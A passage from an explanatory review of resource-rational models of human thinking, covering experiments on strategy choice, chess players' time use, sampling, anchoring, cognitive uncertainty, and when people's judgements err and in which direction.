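A better test mixes problems that call for different strategies. Lieder and Griffiths recruited 100 people online and taught them two ways to sort a list of numbers into ascending order. Cocktail sort moves back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is quick when the list is short or nearly sorted, but very slow when the list is long and nearly reversed. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones, and takes about the same time whatever order the numbers start in.

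Lieder and Griffiths had already timed 200 other people to estimate how long each comparison and each move takes. These estimates, combined with standard step counts for each method, imply that sorting a completely reversed list of 64 numbers takes about 17 minutes with cocktail sort and about 7 with merge sort. If only one number is out of place, cocktail sort takes about a minute.

Participants practised on 11 lists, none longer than 32 numbers. They then saw 18 new lists and chose a method for each, knowing they would have to sort one of the lists with the method they had chosen for it. The long lists among these had 49 to 64 numbers, so participants had to extrapolate from practice.

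| Type of list | Faster method | How often people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly sorted | cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly sorted | cocktail sort | 27% |

Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was faster than where it was slower.

Older learning theories could not predict this. SSL and a similar theory, RELACS, give each strategy one overall score. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists, so a simulated person who learns this way prefers cocktail sort even for a long reversed list, where it is much slower.

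A third theory, SCADS, does distinguish types of problem, such as long lists and nearly sorted lists. But each use of a strategy strengthens its link to the type of problem it was used on, and participants had practised the two methods unequally, which skewed the simulated learner's choices. SCADS also had trouble with combinations of features, which matter here because cocktail sort is slow only when a list is both long and far from sorted.

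Lieder and Griffiths also gave SCADS categories tailored to the experiment, such as "long and inverted", and a reward that accounted for time spent. This version chose adaptively in 59% of simulations, compared with 70.5% for their own model. Their model failed when they either removed the features or stopped it from weighing benefits against time. People did better than both models.

Lieder and Griffiths simulated many experiments and picked this one because it separated the theories well and was short enough to run. It is therefore a strong test between the theories, but everyday problems may not have such clear features. Participants also chose openly between two named methods they had just learned, which may differ from how people use a mental shortcut without deliberately choosing it.

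### Learning to think less, and to think more

If people learn how valuable thinking is, they should think less when it gains them little. Lieder and Griffiths tested this with another 100 people, who played three four-minute rounds of a gambling game. On each problem, players could uncover payoffs, pick a gamble or skip to the next problem. On a quarter of the problems, every gamble yielded about 1,000 points. The best policy was to immediately pick any gamble on those problems and skip all the others. Even gambles with payoffs anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000 points weren't worth examining, because players could use the time to reach the next 1,000-point problem.

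Participants partly learned this. They went from examining payoffs on 37% of problems in the first round to 19% in the last, and earned more points per second. But they examined the high-stakes problems most, uncovering about three payoffs on each, when they should have skipped them.

Boredom could also have explained the drop in effort, so Lieder and Griffiths ran the opposite experiment. They recruited 201 people and kept the 144 who passed an attention check. At first, half of the games had payoffs of up to 100 points, so games with payoffs of up to 10 points weren't worth much thought. They then removed the high-stakes games, which left the low-stakes games as the only way to win points.

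Over the next three rounds, the proportion of small games in which participants examined any payoffs rose from 49% to 59%, and the average number they examined per small game rose from 5.0 to 6.4. They examined fewer payoffs than before in games where every payoff was negative. Boredom can't explain why they worked harder on the games that had become worthwhile.

In both experiments, Lieder and Griffiths's model correctly predicted the direction of the change in people's behavior but overestimated its size. People cut back less than the model predicted in the first experiment, and in the second it predicted that they would engage with 20% to 30% more of the small games than they did. Participants had moved only part of the way from their old habits to the best policy, so laziness alone doesn't explain the gap.

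### Fifty versions of one game

Krueger and colleagues tested a much wider range of conditions with Mouselab, the game in which players uncover payoffs before choosing one of six gambles. The 50 versions combined two levels of stakes, five probability distributions and five fees for uncovering a payoff, from zero to 8 points. Because each of the 2,368 participants made all 20 choices in one version, the experiment shows how behaviour differs between groups, but not whether the same person changes strategy when conditions change.

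An algorithm grouped the 47,360 choices by which cells the player had opened, and did the same for the resource-rational model's choices. The model's choices fell into four groups, one for each strategy from the previous section.

| Strategy | What the player opens | When the model uses it more |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | nearly every cell | when looking is free |
| Take-the-Best | every gamble's payoff under the likeliest outcome | when one outcome is much likelier than the rest |
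| Satisficing Take-the-Best | payoffs under the likeliest outcome, until one is high enough | when stakes are low or looking is expensive |
| The same, with extra checks | some or all payoffs under the likeliest outcome, then the second likeliest outcome for the best gambles | when stakes are high or the outcomes are about equally likely |

People used all four strategies. Higher stakes, more lopsided odds and higher fees each shifted their choice of strategy in the direction the model predicted.

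The model's predictions were wrong in some conditions. Even when looking was free, people were more likely to use satisficing with extra checks than to open nearly everything. When the outcomes were about equally likely, the model relied on extra checks, while people often chose a gamble at random without looking at anything, which the model never did. Krueger and colleagues left out random choices, and patterns that matched none of the four strategies, from their main comparison of how often people and the model used each strategy. That comparison therefore makes people and the model look more alike than they were.

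The amount of looking also differed. On average, people opened 3.8 fewer cells than the model and earned 57% as many points. Krueger and colleagues divided the missing points among four causes:

- **Choosing the wrong strategy** accounted for 63%. More than half of this came from choosing at random when it would have been better to look.
- **Hidden effort**, such as moving the mouse and taking in the numbers, accounted for 23%.
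- **Using a strategy imperfectly**, for instance by accepting too low a payoff, accounted for 7.2%.
- **Misusing what they had seen**, by picking a gamble that wasn't the best on the evidence uncovered, accounted for 6.8%.

By this accounting, people would have earned about 73% of the model's points if they had never chosen at random when they should have looked. Failing to start thinking at all therefore lost them more points than any other mistake. Once people had uncovered some payoffs, they used them well.

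The figure for hidden effort is the least certain. Krueger and colleagues raised the model's fee until the model looked as little as people did, and measured how many points it lost. This method assumes that people looked less because looking took effort and that they balanced that effort correctly, but they may have looked less than they should.

All these figures come from the 2022 preprint. According to its abstract, people tend to collect too little information. The abstract of the published article, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, omits this but still includes the finding that people's strategy choices don't always fully exploit the structure of the environment.

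### What people know and what the task demands

The best shortcut depends on more than stakes and fees. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) argue that it also depends on what a person already knows about the evidence. They built a model that learns to make decisions with limited computation by practising on many problems from the same environment, then varied what the model knew in advance.

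Suppose a man is choosing between two films and can see each film's average rating, whether it won an Oscar and whether he knows the director. Binz and colleagues's model makes a different prediction for each of three states of knowledge:

- If he knows which clue is most informative, but not how much each should count, he should use the best clue alone. If that is the rating, he picks the film with the higher rating.
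- If he knows only that all three are good signs, he should give them equal weight and pick the film with more signs in its favour.
- If he knows neither the ranking of the clues nor whether each is a good or bad sign, he should learn a separate weight for each from experience.

Binz and colleagues tested these predictions in three experiments and report that the vast majority of participants used a shortcut when it was the best strategy given limited computation. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people use one-clue shortcuts. Most studies that found them made looking up information costly, and studies also differed in what participants knew about the clues.

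The same question arises in perception, where people can take in more or less detail. Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, showed students 49 coloured circles for half a second, then asked which of two or four colours had been more common. They compared three models of the information people have when they answer. In the simplest, people know only which colour seemed most common. In the other two, they have information about either the two most common colours or all four.

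An earlier study by Yeon and Rahnev had favoured the simplest model, which suggested that people can't use more detail in such decisions than that model includes. But the most common colour in that study was always one of the possible answers, so participants had little reason to remember the others. In three experiments, each with 30 new students, Lee and colleagues changed the task so that remembering only the most common colour would work less and less well.

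The first experiment added questions that left out the most common colour, but the results didn't clearly favour any model. The second changed the numbers of circles of each colour to 20, 17, 9 and 3, so that knowing the two most common colours was enough for every question except a choice between the two rarest. In the phase that resembled Yeon and Rahnev's task, on questions that included the most common colour, the two-colour model was about 54 times as likely as the simplest model and 13 times as likely as the four-colour model. In the third experiment, half of the questions were about the two rarest colours, and the four-colour model was almost a million times as likely as the two-colour model.

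People therefore seem able to use much more detail than the original task revealed, and to do so when they need it. But the numbers of circles changed again in the third experiment, to 23, 19, 6 and 1, and the session was shorter, so clearer differences between colours and less fatigue may explain some of the change in results.

### Chess players and their clocks

Most laboratory researchers either set what people give up by thinking or have to assume it. Online chess lets them measure it, because the clock records how long a player spends on each move. Chess engines, which play much better than any human, can estimate how much a player stands to gain by thinking. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used these move times and engine estimates to study more than 12 million games from the website Lichess in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*.

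For each position, they had the engine Stockfish choose a move after searching only one move ahead, to represent a player who barely thinks. They then had it search 15 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, a depth at which it plays above grandmaster level. The benefit of thinking is

$$\Delta U = U(m_{\text{deep}}) - U(m_{\text{quick}})$$

where *m*<sub>deep</sub> is the best move found by the deep search, *m*<sub>quick</sub> is the move chosen by the quick search, and *U* is the chance of winning after each move, according to the deep search. For example, if the quick move leaves a player with a 35% chance of winning and the deep move leaves her with 55%, the benefit is 0.20. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

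Players spent longer on moves where the benefit of thinking was greater, under all 11 time settings. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in games with one minute per player and by about 6.7 seconds in games with ten minutes. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. But within a single player's game, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was only around 0.1 to 0.2, so the benefit of thinking explains average behaviour across many games much better than it explains how long one player takes over one move.

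Players also can't know the benefit of further thought before they think. If two moves look about equally good and the player's first impressions are unreliable, further thought is worthwhile even if it ends up confirming her first choice. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated an expected benefit, averaged over what a deeper search might reveal. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where thinking would not have changed the move, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher.

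To measure the cost, Russek and colleagues calculated how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Losing ten seconds matters little to a player with five minutes left, but it can decide the game for a player with fifteen seconds. The cost of thinking also rises faster than the time spent. They illustrate this kind of cost with the formula

$$\text{cost} = a\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{b}$$

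where *t* is the time spent on the move, *T* is the time left on the clock, *a* is a positive constant and *b* is greater than 1. The longest a player should be willing to think is then *T*(Δ*U*/*a*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>. If *b* is 2, a move with four times the benefit justifies at most twice as much thought, and halving the time left halves the most she should spend. If every second had the same cost, four times the benefit would justify four times as much thought.

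As predicted, real players thought longer when thinking was more beneficial, though by less and less as the benefit grew, and they thought longer in games with more time. The predictions fit less well for time remaining within a game. The best policy is to move faster as the clock runs down, but players changed their pace less than this and were slowest in the middle of their available time. Russek and colleagues suggest that players move quickly at the start because they have planned their openings in advance. The researchers did not try to predict exactly how many seconds a player would spend.

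Howard (2021), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested whether chess players think for the right amount of time on each move. A player who uses her clock optimally thinks until another second would improve the current move by no more than that second would be worth later in the game. Howard estimated both values from about 25 million moves on Lichess, in games with between 15 seconds and 15 minutes per player. Howard estimated the value of extra thought by comparing moves made in similar situations under different time limits.

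For the best players, Howard could not reject the hypothesis that the two values were equal, at any time limit. Weaker players sped up when time was short, but still spent too long on their moves. The result for the best players is consistent with ideal use of time but doesn't prove it, because the test could miss small errors. The difference between strong and weak players doesn't show that practice teaches people to manage time, since people who manage time well may be more likely to become strong players.

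Lichess beeps and changes the colour of the clock when a player is running low on time. Howard found that players moved faster after this warning and made larger mistakes on average, as expected if they had been undervaluing their remaining time. The warning had more effect on weaker players.

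## When do people's judgements become less accurate, and in which direction?

People judge less accurately when a problem is hard, when time is short and when they have little to gain from being right. The direction of their errors depends on how they save effort. Someone who imagines only one or two possibilities gives answers that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Someone who starts from a convenient number and adjusts it usually stops too close to that number. People who think mainly of dramatic outcomes overestimate how often those outcomes happen. People who are unsure how to work out an answer tend to give a middling one.

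### Deciding on one imagined outcome

A driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. If she had time to weigh everything she knows about the city's traffic, she would conclude that the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster. She doesn't have time, but she can picture how the traffic might look today. Each picture, which statisticians call a sample, has a 70% chance of favouring the bridge.

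Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated how often such a person will be right if she follows the majority of her samples. If *p* is the probability that the bridge is faster and *q* is the probability that most of her samples favour it, her chance of being right is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The first term covers the days when she takes the bridge and it is faster, and the second covers the days when she takes the tunnel and it is faster. She is right 58% of the time with one sample (*q* = 0.7), 61% with three samples (*q* = 0.784), and 63% with five. With unlimited samples, she would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time.

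Tossing a coin would give her 50% accuracy, so the first sample adds eight percentage points and the next two together add only about three. The formula also implies that one sample is never more than 12.5 points less accurate than unlimited thought. The gap is small on very hard questions, because even unlimited thought does little better than chance, and on very easy ones, because the first sample nearly always favours the right answer.

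Taking more samples also leaves less time for other decisions. Vul and colleagues imagine someone with 100 seconds who earns $1 for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. Each decision takes one second to carry out, and each sample takes another second. If she guesses, she makes 100 decisions and earns about $50. If she takes one sample each time, she makes only 50 decisions, so she would have to get every one right to earn $50.

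Thinking is more worthwhile when decisions take longer to carry out. The table shows how many right answers she would get in an hour if each sample takes one second and the better option is right 70% of the time.

| Time to carry out a decision | No samples | One sample | Three samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,800 | 1,044 | 552 | 381 |
| 10 seconds | 180 | 190 | 170 | 152 |
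| 60 seconds | 30.0 | 34.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |

Even when each decision takes a minute, taking five samples instead of one gets her only one more right answer per hour. Averaging over questions of every difficulty, Vul and colleagues found that the first sample is worth taking only if acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, guessing earns nothing on average, and one sample is best until acting takes about ten times as long as sampling.

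These results apply to a long series of similar decisions, where finishing one early lets the person start the next. Someone deciding whether to have an operation doesn't have dozens of equally important decisions waiting, so the results don't imply that she should hurry.

There is evidence that people rely on very few samples. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, participants predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times. But individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had imagined a single cake. When the same person guesses twice, the errors are independent, as they would be if each guess came from a separate sample.

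Michael Mozer and two co-authors objected that a person who uses only two samples is doing something quite different from reasoning by probability, and may just be remembering a couple of examples. Vul and colleagues reply that using a few samples can be the best way to approximate such reasoning when time matters. The scatter in people's answers fits both descriptions, but its lack of a consistent direction matters more for predicting errors. Averaging several people's answers should therefore remove much of the scatter.

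Rare outcomes are an exception. An outcome with a 10% chance of happening is missing from a set of five samples 59% of the time, so most people who rely on five samples will act as if it can't happen. This fits psychologists' finding that people who learn about gambles by trying them tend to give rare outcomes less weight than the probabilities justify. People who read the probabilities instead usually give rare outcomes too much weight.

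### Why dramatic outcomes come to mind too often

Ignoring a rare outcome can be disastrous. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, give the example of a person invited to play Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, where the thrill of surviving is worth 1 and death is worth minus one billion. If she imagines only one outcome, drawn according to the true odds, there is a five-in-six chance that she will picture herself surviving and agree to play. She would need 51 samples to refuse at least 99.99% of the time. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, she would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of considering it.

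Lieder and colleagues propose that extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants. In their model, the probability *q* of imagining outcome *o* is

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\cdot |u(o) - \bar{u}|$$

where *p*(*o*) is the outcome's true probability, *u*(*o*) is its utility and *ū* is the utility the person is used to in such situations. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Under this rule, a single sample is enough to make the person refuse Russian roulette more than 99.99% of the time.

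The rule distorts the odds, but it can produce a less noisy estimate. For example, an inspector might want to estimate the total weekly takings of a street with one supermarket, which takes $91,000, and nine kiosks, which take $1,000 each. If she visits one shop at random and multiplies its takings by ten, she has a 90% chance of getting $10,000 and a 10% chance of getting $910,000. These estimates average out to the true total of $100,000, but each one is badly wrong. She would do better to make each shop's chance of being chosen proportional to its approximate size, then correct for having favoured the supermarket. Her estimate would then be close to $100,000 whichever shop she visited.

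People can make this correction only roughly, because they don't know exactly how much their memory favours each outcome. In the model, they give extreme samples less weight, but some bias remains. Lieder and colleagues argue that this bias is worth accepting to reduce the variance, which measures how much an estimate varies at random. An estimate's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Doubling the number of samples cuts the squared bias to about a quarter but the variance only to about a half, so with many samples, reducing the variance matters more.

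This argument is weakest when people take only one or two samples. A person who takes one sample judges Russian roulette to be six times as bad as it is, although she is right to refuse. Lieder and colleagues also consider a choice between a sure dollar and a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1, so it is worth $9 on average. For such choices, their model favours the outcomes that make the biggest difference between the two options, so winning comes to mind about 84% of the time. A person who imagines two outcomes, and picks the option that does better more often, chooses the ticket 84% of the time. If she drew two outcomes according to the true odds, she would draw at least one win only 19% of the time.

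But 71% of the time she imagines two wins. By the model's formula, she then judges the ticket to be worth $98 more than the sure dollar, when it is really worth $8 more. So the shortcut may help people choose between options but still lead them to badly misjudge what an option is worth.

It can also lead to bad choices. A $1 lottery ticket with a one-in-two-million chance of winning $1 million loses its buyer 50 cents on average. By the same formula, winning comes to mind a third of the time, so a person who acts on one sample buys the ticket one time in three.

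To test whether people overestimate extreme events, Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online and kept the 78 who passed attention checks. Participants estimated how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and rated how extreme each event was. The more extreme the event, the more they tended to overestimate it, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%, and underestimated moving home by 52%.

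Rarity could explain part of this pattern. Extreme events such as murder are also rare, and people who are unsure of a number tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Heavy news coverage could also contribute. Experiments by Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch, which Lieder and colleagues review, provide better evidence. Even when extreme and moderate outcomes were equally frequent, people remembered the extreme ones more often, overestimated their frequency and gave them more weight in decisions.

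Small samples and selective memory bias judgements of rare, extreme outcomes in opposite directions. People tend to underestimate such an outcome when they rely on a few random samples, which usually don't include it, and to overestimate it when selective memory brings it to mind. Predicting the direction of the error therefore requires considering whether the person has ever come across the outcome. A driver who has never had an accident or heard much about one has little to remember, and may underestimate the risk.

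### Stopping too close to the starting number

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from an available number, called an anchor, and adjust it too little.

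In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), Lieder and three co-authors attribute the small adjustments to the time that adjusting takes. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly makes small random changes to her estimate, usually keeping those that make it more plausible given what she knows. She makes the number of changes that minimises the expected sum of two penalties, one for the time she spends and one for her error.

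For example, suppose a woman's first guess about a bus is 20 minutes wrong and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, on average. Each minute of error loses her 10 points, and each step takes time worth 15 points. The first step saves her 40 points, the fifth saves about 16 and a sixth would save only 13, so she should stop after five steps, when she is still 6.6 minutes off. If each step took time worth 30 points, she should stop after two, when she is 12.8 minutes off.

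Because the model fixes the number of steps in advance, the same fraction of the gap always remains. Her average estimate is therefore

$$\hat{x} = a + \beta\,(x - a)$$

where *a* is the anchor, *x* is the correct value and β is the fraction of the gap she closes. The bias grows in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the correct value. β should rise when errors cost more and fall when time costs more.

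In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested this by asking people to make predictions about buses. Participants read about a commuter such as Jacob, whose buses leave at 8:01 and 8:21 on average but are often late. After seeing ten past departures and practising, they saw when Jacob reached the stop and predicted when he would leave. They started each prediction with 100 points. In some rounds, they lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, or both.

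In the first experiment (24 of 30 participants kept), people had to find their own starting point. In the second (43 of 60 kept), they first had to say whether Jacob would leave before or after a suggested time. The table shows β, the share of the gap participants closed.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Own starting point, time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Own starting point, time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |
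| Suggested time, time costs nothing | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Suggested time, time costs points | 24.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when they lost points for errors and less when they lost points for taking time, even though 100 points in the first experiment were worth only one cent. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that because the experiments tested only two levels of each penalty, they can't show whether people vary their effort gradually or switch between a fast method and a slow one.

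The percentages themselves are harder to interpret. Buses are partly unpredictable, so even the best possible forecaster would overestimate the shortest delays and underestimate the longest, giving a β below 100% without any anchoring. The changes between conditions are therefore better evidence of limited effort than the size of β in any one condition. People also closed 19.6% of the gap when they lost points for time but not for errors, although they would have scored highest by clicking immediately.

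The suggested times also affected predictions less than they would have if people had simply adjusted from them. Each suggested time was three minutes after a scheduled bus, so the times for Jacob's buses were 20 minutes apart. If people had started from those times and closed about 30% of the gap, their average predictions in the two conditions should have differed by about 14 minutes, but they differed by only two. People probably started mostly from their own idea of a typical departure, which the suggestion shifted slightly.

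Earlier experiments, which Lieder and his co-authors review in their 2017 paper, generally support the idea that adjusting an estimate away from the anchor takes effort. People adjust less under time pressure, when distracted and after drinking alcohol. The anchoring bias is larger when people know less about the quantity they are estimating, and expertise reduces the bias without eliminating it.

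Paying people for accuracy usually made them adjust more from anchors they had generated themselves, but often had no effect when the experimenter supplied the anchor. In 2010, Joseph Simmons and two colleagues proposed that payment helps only if people know in which direction to adjust. Someone who suspects that an anchor is wrong, but doesn't know whether it is too high or too low, may think harder without getting closer to the truth.

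### When people don't know how to work out the answer

Some errors persist even when people have all the relevant facts. A woman who knows a ticket has a 35% chance of paying $20 may still be unsure how much it is worth to her. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured this doubt by asking people to value such a ticket and then say how certain they were that its true value to them was within 50 cents of their answer. They asked similar questions about probability puzzles and stock market forecasts in experiments with more than 3,000 participants. People expressed some doubt about 83% of their ticket values, 93% of their answers to the puzzles and 97% of their forecasts.

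Enke and Graeber's theory is that people who are unsure of the best answer move towards a default, which is often somewhere in the middle. In slides on the theory, Enke (2022) writes the average decision as

$$\text{decision} = \lambda\, a^{*} + (1-\lambda)\, d$$

where *a*\* is the best decision, *d* is the default and λ is between 0 and 1. More doubt means a lower λ. This is the anchoring formula with the default as the anchor. If λ is 0.6 and the default is 50%, a person treats a 10% chance as 26% and a 90% chance as 74%. She seems optimistic about unlikely successes and pessimistic about likely ones, although the same confusion causes both errors.

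As predicted, people who reported more doubt responded less to differences in the true probabilities in all three kinds of task. Among people who reported no doubt about their ticket values, the median answer reflected the true probabilities almost exactly. People who were less sure of their answers to the probability puzzles also paid less attention to background proportions, the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's participants made with the engineers and lawyers.

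Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder without changing the right answers. For some participants, they wrote a 10% chance as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%. These participants felt less certain and gave answers closer to the middle. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the added complexity must have caused the change. The experiment doesn't show whether people calculate less accurately or choose a safe answer because they know they are unsure, and Enke and Graeber leave this open.

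Asking people how sure they are gives useful but limited information. When participants saw the same ticket or puzzle twice, their reported doubt was fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.7. But it correlated only about 0.3 with how much their answers changed. People can also feel certain of a wrong method, in which case asking how sure they are will not reveal the error.

In *Behavioral attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 30 experiments on economic decisions as varied as saving, taxes and strategic games. In 93% of them, people who were less certain of their best decision responded less when the circumstances changed. According to a 2024 version of the paper, people's responses were always weaker than they should have been in the decisions with an objectively right answer. For example, suppose demand for a shop's bread doubles and the owner should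 raise her order from 100 loaves to 200. If her default is the old order and λ is 0.6, she will order only 160.

People respond most strongly to changes in a problem near what Enke and colleagues call simple points, where the best decision is obvious. Farther away, they become less certain and respond less. For example, a ticket certain to pay $20 is worth $20, and most people will see that a 99% chance of $20 is worth slightly less. They have more trouble saying how much less a 65% chance is worth than a 75% chance.

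This theory's main weakness is that it doesn't predict what the default will be. Half is a natural guess for a probability, but a salary or a prison sentence has no obvious midpoint. To predict the direction of an error, the modeller has to know or assume the default, as they would the anchor in an anchoring model.

The theory also doesn't require people to choose how much effort to put in. Higher stakes should reduce people's errors if thinking longer would reduce their confusion, but may change nothing if they don't know how to do the calculation. *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities* (Morrison and Taubinsky, 2019) reports evidence for the first possibility from an online shopping experiment in which the displayed prices left out sales tax. Some shoppers reacted too little to the tax and others too much, but both errors shrank when the stakes were higher.

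These results suggest that shoppers used different rules of thumb when little was at stake. One might ignore the tax, while another might round 7% up to 10%. Their errors would go in opposite directions, so an average over all shoppers would hide both.

### Is it risk or complexity?

When people choose between gambles, they usually show a fourfold pattern. They take risks for unlikely gains and avoid them for likely gains, and they do the reverse with losses. Enke and Graeber argue that the pattern arises when people find probabilities hard to use and treat them as closer to the middle than they are. Many economists instead attribute it to people's actual preferences about risk.

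In a 2024 study, the economist Ryan Oprea tested the second explanation by removing the risk. A ticket with a 10% chance of $20 has a riskless counterpart that always pays 10% of $20, or $2. Working out its value takes the same arithmetic, but feelings about risk should not affect the answer. Enke and Graeber report that Oprea found the fourfold pattern in these riskless problems too, and that it was strongly correlated with cognitive uncertainty. If people value a sure $2 at well over $2 because they find its description confusing, the same confusion could explain much of what looks like a taste for long shots.

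Other researchers have since disputed whether Oprea's participants understood the task. A participant who mistook the sure payment for a gamble would value it as she values any gamble, so her answer would reflect her attitude to risk. The results support Oprea's conclusion only if participants understood the rules but found the arithmetic hard. The most informative comparison is therefore among participants who showed they understood that they would receive a fixed amount.

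The finding that complexity makes errors worse doesn't depend on the dispute, because Enke and Graeber's harder problems kept the risk the same and changed only how difficult the numbers were to use. The dispute leaves open how much of people's behaviour towards risk is error, and so whether a person who refuses a good gamble needs help with the calculation or simply dislikes the gamble.

### Hard positions in chess

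In chess, researchers can compare a problem's difficulty with other causes of error. Computers have solved the game for positions with six or fewer pieces, so researchers can identify mistakes with certainty. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to check 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an online chess server and 880,000 by top tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

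They measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, β, which here means the share of legal moves that are blunders. (It is unrelated to the β in the anchoring formula.) If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 would be blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9. They found that a simple formula roughly matches how often people blunder:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\,\beta}$$

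Here, a player is *c* times as likely to choose a given safe move as a given blunder. The best-fitting *c* is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When 90% are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. The tournament players do better in both cases, but they blunder more often in the harder positions than the amateurs do in the easier ones.

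Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which of the amateurs' moves would be blunders. They used 600,000 moves, half of them blunders, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used to predict a blunder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of the player and opponent | 55% |
| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| All of these | 75% |

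Knowing players' skill and remaining time did not improve predictions of chess blunders that already included the position's difficulty. Skill mattered more when Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position. For 25 common positions, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, the time left on both clocks with 54%, and the two together with 63%. In a few positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

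Skill does little to predict whether a player's next move will be a mistake, yet a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. This is because a game contains many moves, and a slightly lower chance of error on each one can add up to a large advantage.

The weak effect of time may be particular to these games, which gave each player only three minutes. The blunder rate was nearly flat until about the last ten seconds, then rose sharply. Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position, probably because they were unsure what to do. This fits Russek and colleagues' finding that players think longer when thinking is more valuable, and it means that slower answers aren't always more reliable.

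Difficulty is harder to measure outside chess. Anderson and colleagues calculated it from a complete solution of the game, and nobody has such a solution for medical diagnosis or investment. Chess players who judged positions by looking at them were worse than a computer model at spotting where others would go wrong. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and judged in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model.

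### Which errors to expect

The table lists the errors to expect under five conditions. Of these, poor feedback has the weakest evidence. Learning theories predict that people who don't find out when they are wrong will keep using a familiar shortcut after it stops working, so their errors will be biased in the same direction as the shortcut. People in some professions get much more feedback than people in others.

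| Condition | Predicted error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | More scatter, less adjustment from an anchor, and cruder rules of thumb whose direction varies from person to person | Fairly strong. Higher stakes reduced errors in the experiments by Lieder and colleagues and by Morrison and Taubinsky, but payment often fails to help when someone else supplies the anchor. |
| Time pressure | Answers closer to the starting number, and more scatter | Fairly strong for anchoring. In the three-minute chess games that Anderson and colleagues studied, time mattered mainly in the last ten seconds. |
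| Complexity | Answers closer to a default, often in the middle, and weak responses to change | Strong. Enke and Graeber made problems harder and saw the error grow, and the pattern appeared in most of 30 later experiments. How far it explains attitudes to risk is in dispute. |
| Unfamiliarity | A larger pull towards anchors, and use of the wrong strategy on problems that only look familiar | Moderate for anchors, where knowledge and expertise reduce the bias. The second prediction comes mainly from theory. |
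| Poor feedback | Continued use of a shortcut that no longer works | Weak. It is an inference from experiments in which people needed feedback to find the right strategy. |

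## Could the theory be wrong, and do rival models predict people better?

The theory is almost certainly wrong if it means that people make the best possible use of their time and mental capacity. It has done better at predicting when people will think harder and when they will take a shortcut. Models trained on large datasets of human choices usually predict people more accurately than the theory does on tasks similar to those in their training data. Researchers have not yet shown which kind of model does better on tasks that are new to both.

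### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

The woman from the earlier example can use a careful method (95% accurate, 40 seconds) or a shortcut (80% accurate, 5 seconds). If a right answer is worth $5 to her, the shortcut is the better choice only when her time is worth more than about 2.1 cents per second. Suppose she takes the shortcut. A modeller who values her time at one cent per second must call this a mistake, but can raise the figure and call her choice optimal. If she had used the careful method, any figure below 2.1 cents would have made that choice optimal too.

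The procedure in Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article lets a modeller try different mental limits until the model fits. In a commentary published with the article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objects that he thinks it isn't hard, for most experiments, to find limits that make behaviour look nearly rational. For example, people often make too little use of probabilities that an experimenter tells them. A modeller can say that they remember the probabilities in a distorted form but decide well given what they remember. The same choices could come from people who remember the probabilities fairly accurately and use them badly. Rahnev argues that only a model specified in advance, with no adjustable numbers, could support a claim about human rationality, and that very few papers test one.

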